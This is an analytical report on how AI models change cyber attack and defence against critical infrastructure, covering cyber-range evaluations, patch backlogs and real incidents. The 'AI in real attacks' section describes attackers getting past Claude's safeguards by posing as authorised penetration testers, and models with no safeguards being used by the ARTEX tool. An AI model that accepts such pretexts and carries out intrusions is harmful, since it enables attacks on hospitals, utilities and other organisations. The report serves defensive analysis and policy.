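Some exposed organisations do not appear in the table. Jaguar Land Rover, a car maker, reported direct costs of about £196 million from a cyber attack in 2025, and the NCSC believes the attack helped hold UK economic growth to 0.1% in the third quarter. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be less mature. A government that protects only the sectors it officially lists as critical could miss these businesses.

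Biosecurity rates low on reach because an attacker needs more than information. It rates high on weakness because a population may have no immunity to a new pathogen, and high on repair because new vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Covid-19 showed how far a pathogen can spread. How much AI helps a biological attacker is disputed, so a medium rating is a compromise.

Secrecy makes military and nuclear systems the hardest to rate. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports Horne's claim that Russia is making sustained attempts to penetrate UK military networks, and notes that Moscow has repeatedly denied such accusations. Attempts alone do not show that the networks are weak. Armed forces are also adding AI to their own systems, and the NCSC thinks adding AI gives attackers more to target in military and other networks,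 according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

### Access gained before a crisis

Some attackers break into a system years before they intend to do any damage, which is called pre-positioning. A government might do this so that, in a war, it could cut power or water in an enemy's cities without first finding a way in.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state, is the best-known example. NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* records that the UK co-signed a joint advisory about the group, which US agencies and their allies published in February 2024. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Vzglyad's *Axios* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of reporting by the news site Axios, reports that the group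 spent more than five years inside US water, energy, transport and communications networks. The high reach ratings for those four sectors are based on this evidence, which shows what a patient state can reach. Criminals may find the same networks much harder to enter.

Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, gained access to telephone companies' call records, which show who talks to whom. In a joint advisory from August 2025, agencies treated the wider campaign as espionage. They said the intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that they had seen no use of zero-days. But an intruder who controls a network's routers may also be able to interrupt traffic, so an operator that finds such an intruder cannot safely assume that spying is the only aim.

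Both campaigns began before today's AI models existed, so they are not evidence of what AI can do. But AI could let less patient or less skilled groups gain the same kind of access. Pre-positioning also makes patching less effective, because a patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Operators of essential services therefore have to patch their networks and also search them for intruders.

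States attack power systems even outside wartime. The UK and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. According to the NCSC, 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded.

### How one failure disables other sectors

Nearly every other sector needs electricity and telecommunications. Without power, water pumps stop, card payments fail and mobile phone masts run down their batteries, often within hours. Hospitals can switch to generators, but these need fuel, and filling stations need electricity to pump it.

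In April 2025 a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal stopped trains and cut off phone service and card payments. A faulty update at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers in July 2022 left more than 12 million customers without service, took down a national debit card network and prevented some callers from reaching emergency services. Both show how far a power or telecoms failure can spread, although neither was a cyberattack.

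The power and communications sectors also depend on each other. Engineers use communications networks to monitor distant substations and coordinate repairs, and those networks need power. If both fail together, each delays the other's recovery. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns of a "cascading" crisis in which attacks spread rapidly across sectors and supply chains.

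A fragmented grid can limit how far an attack spreads. The United States has thousands of electricity companies and no single switch that controls them all, so even a successful attack would probably stay within one region. *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, describes this as somewhat reassuring.

Fragmented ownership protects a system less than it appears to if the companies share equipment or software. If a thousand utilities run the same vulnerable product, AI agents could exploit the same flaw to attack many of them at once. Fragmentation also leaves many small utilities that cannot afford a security team. It protects best when the companies also use different equipment and software and can disconnect from their neighbours.

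### Likelihood and worst-case harm give different orders

The first three columns of the table matter most for a government that wants to prevent the most probable attacks. Hospitals, water and local government rate high on all three. So does widely used software, although attackers mostly use it as a way into other systems. Electricity ranks just below them because AI probably gives attackers less help in causing a large blackout.

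On 22 November 2026 Axios reported interviews with more than 50 leaders from government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who expected attacks on companies and infrastructure to become constant over the next 18 months. In their good scenario, people occasionally lose banking or flights for a day. Inc. Russia's summary of the interviews adds that an attack that blacks out a whole region would probably require a state. Horacio Rozanski, head of the contractor Booz Allen, called recent outages a "fog before war", and the hedge fund Bridgewater said it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year.

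These expectations add little evidence about how often attacks will happen. Axios chose whom to interview, and some of those people sell cybersecurity services. Bridgewater's figure is an assumption for investing and isn't based on how often attacks have happened in the past. Most of the recent outages at Microsoft, the bank Chase and US airports, which Axios presented as a mild foretaste, apparently came from organisations' efforts to protect their own systems, so they are also poor support. They do suggest that rushed hardening can cause outages.

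A government that wants to prevent the worst possible harm should look instead at how hard damage is to repair and how far it spreads. Biosecurity, military and nuclear systems, and electricity all rate high on both. A three-point scale is too coarse to show how much they differ. A long blackout could kill thousands of people, while a pandemic or nuclear war could kill many millions. Biological and nuclear risks therefore come first on this measure, even though those systems are harder for attackers to reach.

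Multiplying probability by harm combines the two aims, but the answer then depends on a number that nobody can measure well. Suppose, using invented figures, that ransomware attacks on hospitals have a 90% chance of causing 10 deaths in a given year, while a deliberate pandemic has a 0.1% chance of causing a million. The expected deaths are 9 from ransomware and 1,000 from the pandemic. The pandemic would still cause more expected deaths unless its probability were below about 1 in 111,000 a year. Experts who disagree about the real probability of a pandemic could therefore reasonably disagree about which risk should get the next pound of spending.

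## Does AI now help cyber attackers more than defenders?

So far, AI has helped defenders more than attackers with finding flaws in widely used software, but it has helped attackers more with breaking into organisations that have neglected their networks. For example, the developers of a major web browser can find flaws they would have missed two years ago, while a small clinic with one technician faces faster attackers and may have gained nothing from AI.

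The offence-defence balance is how far a technology lowers the cost of attack relative to the cost of defence. Suppose breaking into a company used to cost $10,000 in skilled labour, and keeping intruders out cost $100,000 a year. If AI cuts these costs to $1,000 and $50,000, both sides gain, but the balance moves towards attackers because their cost falls by 90% and the defender's by only 50%. Attackers may still fail after such a shift, since a well-defended bank could remain too difficult for nearly all of them.

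Which side AI helps more depends on the stage of the attack. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence in the rest of this section.

| Stage | Attacker's task | Defender's task | Who gains more from AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Find one usable weakness | Find as many weaknesses as possible first | Defenders in major software, attackers in neglected networks |
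| Exploiting it | Turn the weakness into a way in | Make the weakness difficult to use | Attackers |
| Moving through the network | Reach the most valuable systems | Separate systems and protect administrators' accounts | Attackers |
| Detecting the intruder | Stay hidden, or finish first | Notice the intruder and shut them out | Unclear |
| Repairing | Act before the repair | Write and install a fix | Defenders, mostly in writing the fix |

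### Finding and exploiting flaws

Defenders of major software start with several advantages. A company that sells a program has its source code, the human-readable instructions programmers write, while an attacker often has only the finished product. AI companies have also given selected defenders early access to their best models. According to a Bloomberg editorial carried by the Times Leader, one such scheme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. One fix from the supplier can also protect every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker usually has to break into each customer separately.

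Verifying suspected software flaws has also become cheap. According to the editorial, an AI tool that Microsoft tested on the core of the Linux operating system took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to verify each one. Linux is open source, so attackers can read the same code and, once they have a comparable model, run the same checks at a similar price. In open-source software, defenders' advantage therefore comes mostly from getting the best models first and being able to fix the flaws they find.

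Exploiting vulnerabilities favours attackers, partly because of how AI models learn. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security suggests in War on the Rocks' *Beneath the Surface* that AI might improve faster at tasks like this, where success is easy to verify. An exploit either works or fails, so a developer can score thousands of practice attempts automatically. Defenders rarely get such a clear result, because a network with no alarms may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

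AI models have improved quickly at cyber attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. GPT-6 Astra solved a smaller share of medium challenges (30%) than of hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI. The tests covered only attack, so they cannot show whether defence improved less.

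### Moving through a network

An intruder usually has to get from the first machine they break into to the more valuable ones. AISI measures how well AI models can do this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models try to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, starting after the intruder has gained access. AISI also used this range to compare open-weight and closed models.

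In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase could be chance. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

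AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates for the newest models are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them.

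Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended network because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company separates its corporate, management and research systems, its administrators use a dedicated workstation, and software monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, this range has no planted attack route.

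OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its cyber range, Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five-hour run was the fastest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

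Several features of the test helped the models. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from the start, so they could skip the outer defences. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off. No security team was watching. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

Other features made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had none of the old, forgotten machines that accumulate in real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. But he warned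 against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do once inside an unmonitored network. It is less apt for their ability to break in, because of the router error, or to evade a security team, which AISI did not test. Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027.

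### Detection and repair

The evidence on detection is the most limited. Zero Energy's automated protection did not stop the models, but a human team might have, because every step of an attack gives defenders another chance to notice it. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of discovery, an intruder would have a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95³²). If defenders raised the chance of discovery to 10% per step, the intruder's chance would fall to 3%.

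An attacker needs only one weakness to break into an organisation, so the defender has to protect every system. If an organisation has 100 systems on the internet and each has a 1% chance of an unnoticed weakness, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a weakness. A human attacker might not have had time to check all 100, but an AI agent does. Once the attacker is inside, the defender has the advantage, because noticing one mistake can be enough to end the attack.

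An attacker can also succeed by finishing before anyone responds. A median run of 15 hours would give a team that works day and night a fair chance to intervene, but an organisation whose only technician works office hours would have much less chance. Attacks on less protected networks can be far quicker, so hardening a network also gives defenders more time to detect an attack. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would test these ideas directly.

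AI mostly helps defenders at the repair stage, since attackers have little use for a patch. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* puts the cost at $152 per fix. This is probably the competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, because their figure is also 77%. If so, it describes seven teams' combined results on planted flaws, which is less impressive than one agent finding 77% of the flaws in real software. Organisations still have to install each patch, which is often much slower than writing it.

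### Why small organisations become worth attacking

Criminals who want money have a reason to attack when

**chance of payment × size of payment > cost of the attack**

If a clinic has a 5% chance of paying a $20,000 ransom, an attack on it brings in $1,000 on average. If the attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour, criminals lose money and will probably leave the clinic alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, the attack becomes profitable without any change in the clinic's wealth or defences. These figures are invented, but a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's test cost close to $200. Criminals would still need a comparable model without working safeguards.

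Attackers can also adopt AI faster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that slow adoption by organisations does not hold back attackers. A criminal can download an attack tool and try it the same day, while a hospital that wants an AI security tool has to find the money, check that it protects patient data and train its staff.

### How can few flaws lead to more and faster attacks?

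The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month roughly doubled over the first half of 2026, but hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of those found, according to a report by Google's threat-intelligence team cited by Bloomberg's editors. The low rate is good news because it suggests that most newly found flaws do no harm.

The number of attacks can rise even if the exploitation rate stays low. If researchers disclose 4,000 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 0.2% of them, that is eight flaws. If disclosures double and the rate stays the same, attackers exploit 16. The rate also does not measure how quickly attackers act. They could exploit all 16 within hours of disclosure and ignore the other 7,984, because they choose flaws that are easy to use and present on many machines. Defenders do not know in advance which 16 attackers will choose, so they have to rush to fix many more.

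Google's percentage also leaves out break-ins that do not depend on a disclosed flaw. In November 2026 the NCSC described a rise since September in attacks using autonomous AI tools. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that these tools looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried weak or easily guessed passwords, rather than relying on known, unpatched vulnerabilities. They found in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. Suppliers cannot fix a weak password by issuing a patch.

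### AI in real attacks

In September 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to do much of the hacking in an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of a security company doing authorised tests. People reportedly made only the strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the theft of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by AI, but adds that some researchers doubt it was as successful or as autonomous as reported.

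A year later, attackers no longer had to build their own system. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool released in July and used by various attackers since at least August. ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also found that ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at once.

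ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to models from other developers. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. The tool's author withdrew it in October 2026 because of the abuse, but copies still circulate. Neither this withdrawal nor Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 kept the capability from attackers.

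Most of the known attempts with ARTEX failed. One campaign tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations through a compromised backup service. That figure counts attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, though some reports treated all of the organisations as victims. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. A Chinese espionage group used the tool against more than 200 organisations and breached at least nine. Some breaches may remain undiscovered, so the true rates could be higher. Even at these rates, an attacker who can try thousands of organisations with little effort will find many victims.

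ARTEX also generates a lot of unusual traffic, which may trigger alerts. The FBI worries that defenders will see the alerts too late to coordinate a response. A shutdown about 40 minutes after detection, as at the University of New Mexico's hospitals, could interrupt even a three-hour attack if somebody notices it early.

### Are defenders ahead or overwhelmed?

Bloomberg's editors concluded that defenders "appear to have at least a temporary advantage", because they saw little evidence of criminals achieving widespread success with AI. Accounts from November are much less reassuring. McLaughlin's report for the US broadcaster NPR, *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, described an "explosion" of hackers using AI over the previous month or so. Incident responders, the specialists victims call for help, were exhausted and could not keep up with the calls. Legal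 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) warns that some victims may not get immediate help from the firms they prefer.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Google's figures cover January to June, and ARTEX appeared in July. The editors were right that the sharp rise in newly found flaws had not yet led to a sharp rise in successful attacks, but their evidence does not cover the autumn.

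Later figures do not clearly support the responders either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, published on 3 December, cites data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that ransomware and other destructive attacks had, by some measures, fallen in recent months. Responders could still be busier if more intruders were stealing data without destroying anything, or if victims were calling for help sooner. But McLaughlin did not say how many calls there were, and a shortage of responders would also exhaust them. The responders' accounts are therefore only weak evidence that attackers are winning, though they are good evidence that responders are under strain.

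AI probably helped defenders more than attackers in the first half of 2026, at least in widely used software. By November that advantage was less certain, especially for smaller organisations that lack the money and skills to fix flaws quickly.

### Will AI follow the earlier bug-finding tools?

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic mainly because earlier bug-finding programs ended up mostly helping defenders, even though they were freely available to everyone. One common kind, the fuzzer, feeds software vast numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it fail. Cyber defence organisations paid for much of the development of bug-finding programs.

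AI also seems to help both attackers and defenders find flaws. The DARPA competition, for example, produced AI tools that anyone can use to find and patch them. AI can also find flaws that fuzzers miss. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, discusses flaws that Mythos Preview found in code that had already been through millions of automated tests. One was 27 years old. Such discoveries let developers fix the flaws, but they also mean that years of fuzzing protect a program less than its developers believed.

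The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for the later stages of an attack. A fuzzer only finds flaws, while an AI agent can also exploit them and move through the network. Fuzzers also improved security through a fairly small number of developers, whose fixes reached everyone who used their products. But each organisation has to find and fix its own weak passwords and forgotten servers.

The precedent is therefore a good reason for optimism about browsers, operating systems and other software with active developers. It is a much weaker reason for optimism about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree are at real risk. They call for investing in AI-assisted testing of these organisations' systems and rewarding experts who report flaws in products made outside the technology industry.

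## How can software be repaired as fast as AI finds its flaws?

Developers cannot yet repair software as fast as AI finds its flaws. Companies that fix their own code and control the computers it runs on come closest. Repair is slowest for open-source software that a few people maintain and millions install, because someone has to check and fix each flaw, and then every user has to install the fix.

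### The repair process and the exposure window

A repair takes six steps:

1. Find: a researcher or an AI model spots a suspected flaw.
2. Verify: somebody reproduces the flaw and judges whether an attacker could use it.
3. Disclose: the finder reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code.
4. Write the patch: the maintainers change the code to remove the flaw.
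5. Test: they check that the change works and breaks nothing else.
6. Deploy: everyone who runs the program installs the new version.

AI has sped up finding flaws far more than verifying or fixing them. Verification alone can overwhelm a small team. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises that "a report is a claim, not a verdict", because it may describe a serious flaw, a duplicate, a harmless bug or nothing real. Even wrong reports take time, because a maintainer has to investigate them before rejecting them.

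People who find a software flaw keep it secret at first so that maintainers have time to fix it. By convention, they publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This secrecy protects users less once many people have similar AI models, because a criminal may find the same flaw in the meantime.

For an organisation that runs the software, the danger depends on how long attackers can use the flaw before the organisation removes it. Counting from the day the flaw becomes public,

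**days exposed = days to repair − days to first attack**

with no exposure if the result is negative. If attacks begin 2 days after disclosure and repair takes 30 days, the system is open to attack for 28 days. If repair takes 5 days, it is open for 3.

If AI lets attackers start on the day of disclosure, the slow organisation's exposure rises from 28 days to 30 and the faster one's from 3 to 5. Matching the faster organisation's repair time would then cut the slow one's exposure by 25 days, far more than the 2 days added by faster attackers. Repair isn't complete until the last vulnerable machine is fixed, so a hospital that patches 99 servers in 5 days but forgets another for 30 still gives attackers 30 days to get in.

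Publishing a patch can trigger attacks, because the change shows where the flaw was. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* quotes a November 2026 warning from Google that attackers were using AI to scan software updates, work out what each one fixed and build an attack, all without human involvement.

### Project Glasswing's two counts

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the partners' own software in the first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

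Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. Bloomberg's editors cited a later figure of more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, but it may include minor flaws, so comparing it with the May total could exaggerate the growth.

The other count covers more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

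The table includes open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces them from the company's public tracker. The November figures come from a later version of the tracker (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
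| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The longest queue is for verification. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check. At least 28,000 had been neither reviewed nor reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers, so roughly 4,100 were apparently still waiting to be reported.

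The maintainers' backlog is growing too. Between the two dates, a little over 23 weeks, they received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. At 23 patches a week, clearing the backlog of 4,458 would take almost four years even if no more reports arrived. If maintainers patched twice as many while reports kept arriving at the same rate, the backlog would still grow by more than 100 a week.

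These rates are rough because the November count includes flaws found by more of Anthropic's models, the unchecked reports may contain false alarms that need no patch, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The share of reports with a known patch did rise from 6% to 12%.

In May, Anthropic said there were few patches partly because most reports were still early in their 90-day window. This no longer explains the November figures. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers are overloaded, is more convincing. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

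Businesses have done better with their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, its model Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says businesses did better largely because they can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

### Doubts about the figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence.

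Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. Instead, it publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from its details. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not changed the description. A matching hash does not show whether the flaw was real or serious.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked the public ledger of findings nearly five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 flaws marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The separate lists of public identifiers did not match either. Infrequent bulk updates might explain some of the gap, but until Anthropic reconciles the figures, the number of patches is uncertain by a factor of about two.

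He also doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence because fixes take a long time. The 245 withdrawn findings were 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% error rate that Anthropic's figure implies.

Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but they know which parts of the code an attacker can reach. Counts of "serious" flaws that rely on the model's own ratings are therefore probably too high. Even by the maintainers' ratings, many of the flaws are serious, and the repair backlog would remain even if half of the findings were minor.

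### The PHP flaws

The flaws in PHP, the web programming language, show how a repair can stall at almost every step. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing problems found in a security audit. Nobody knew then how an attacker could use it, so the team put clearer problems first. Several proposed fixes also risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on one.

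On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a web server. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The project then made the repair its top priority, but users waited 71 days for a patch. During that time, two more reports described further ways to attack.

The last days went badly. The maintainers had planned to release the patch on 22 October, but after details leaked on social media, they moved it forward by a day. Calif then published a video of the attack by mistake. Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix early, released its own patched software before the official release, so attackers could study the repair before most users could install it.

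Governments responded by switching off websites. Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the Paris Police Prefecture's website became inaccessible and that the Netherlands took its national digital identity service offline. Belgium's foreign ministry took down its sites, although the country's cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* reports that Finland temporarily shut down its government's public web services.

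Such shutdowns eliminate the exposure but make the service unavailable. Staying online was risky because attacks began almost immediately. *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's technology chief saying that attacks were emerging and that the company's filters for malicious traffic were only a stopgap. Reuters' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says* reports that Cloudflare saw millions of attempts. The foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, had no evidence that hackers had exploited the flaws before disclosure or on patched sites. Secrecy therefore seems to have protected users for most of the ten weeks.

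Installing the patch has taken longer than writing its final version. Censys, a company that scans the internet, estimated that about 45.7 million of 119 million PHP installations were vulnerable at first and about 29 million some time after 29 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). These estimates are uncertain because 62% of the servers do not show which version they run, and some suppliers repair an old version without changing the version number.

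Many owners did not know they had anything to patch. Free Press Journal reports that Don Smith of the security firm Sophos told the BBC that organisations first had to find every place PHP runs, including inside products bought from other companies. Owners of small sites on rented servers often cannot update PHP themselves, and the automatic updates for WordPress, a popular website builder, did not include the fix.

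Understaffing contributed to the delay. The foundation has one full-time employee, Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. But extra programmers would not have settled the disagreement over which fix to use. The foundation called the delay a structural failure, according to @IT, and is changing its rules so that developers can decide by majority vote and leaders step in earlier on difficult problems.

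### The November outages

In November 2026, a series of failures raised the opposite worry, that organisations were changing their systems too quickly. Microsoft's email service failed first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then halted flights across the United States on 13 November, and the bank JPMorgan Chase lost services the following Monday. Outages hit Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) the next day. The table lists the explanations that the Los Angeles Times reported.

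| Organisation | Explanation it gave | Link to an update or upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect overwhelmed servers under certain loads | None stated |
| FAA | A newly installed router caused instability and a data overload | New equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | None stated |
| Apple | An unspecified internal update | Direct |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance of an isolated network | Direct |

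Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to many organisations patching and upgrading old, vulnerable systems. He said they were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated action by another state. McLaughlin also reported that most of the prominent outages came from planned updates, often to fix flaws that AI had helped to find.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. None of the five accounts in the table mentions a patch for a flaw that AI found. Apple's update may have had nothing to do with security. Microsoft and JPMorgan blamed defects without saying what triggered them, which could have been an update. The FAA's account changed several times, and four days after the failure the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the root cause was still unclear. He did rule out the agency's new AI tool.

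Some experts suspected a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. Pressure to patch could be the common cause, since it would lead many organisations to change fragile systems in the same weeks. News organisations also look harder for outages after the first few, so the cluster may seem more unusual than it was.

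Lawmakers asked the Trump administration for briefings on the incidents. Nobody can say how many of these outages resulted from hurried patching until investigators publish what changed in each system shortly before it failed.

### Repairing faster without breaking systems

An organisation with more flaws than it can fix has to choose which to fix first. It can start with the flaws that attackers are already using, which are a very small share of those disclosed. Ranking by severity alone is less useful if almost every flaw is rated "critical", as the difference between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' suggests.

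Exploitation records include a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack. In 2024, the PHP team similarly put off dealing with a problem because nobody had demonstrated an attack. A fast AI attacker could hit thousands of organisations before anyone gave the flaw a higher priority. Organisations therefore also need to consider whether a vulnerable system faces the internet and what would stop working if it failed.

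Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad patch. A company with 10,000 computers might update 100 on the first day, 1,000 on the second and the rest on the third. If the patch makes computers crash, 100 fail instead of 10,000, and staff roll them back to the previous version. But 8,900 computers stay vulnerable until the third day, and rolling back restores the original flaw. The company may then have to block the affected feature or take the system offline until a better patch arrives.

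A staged rollout can also miss some faults. A defect that appears only under heavy load, like the one Microsoft described, may not show up on the first 100 machines. A network that depends on one router cannot update that router in stages, so its operator needs a test copy or a spare. McLaughlin notes that organisations can test patches in controlled environments before releasing them.

AI can also write the patches. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched 61% of all the planted flaws. That is a good result for automatic repair, but planted flaws are easier to fix than a decade-old problem in a program with thousands of add-ons. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release.

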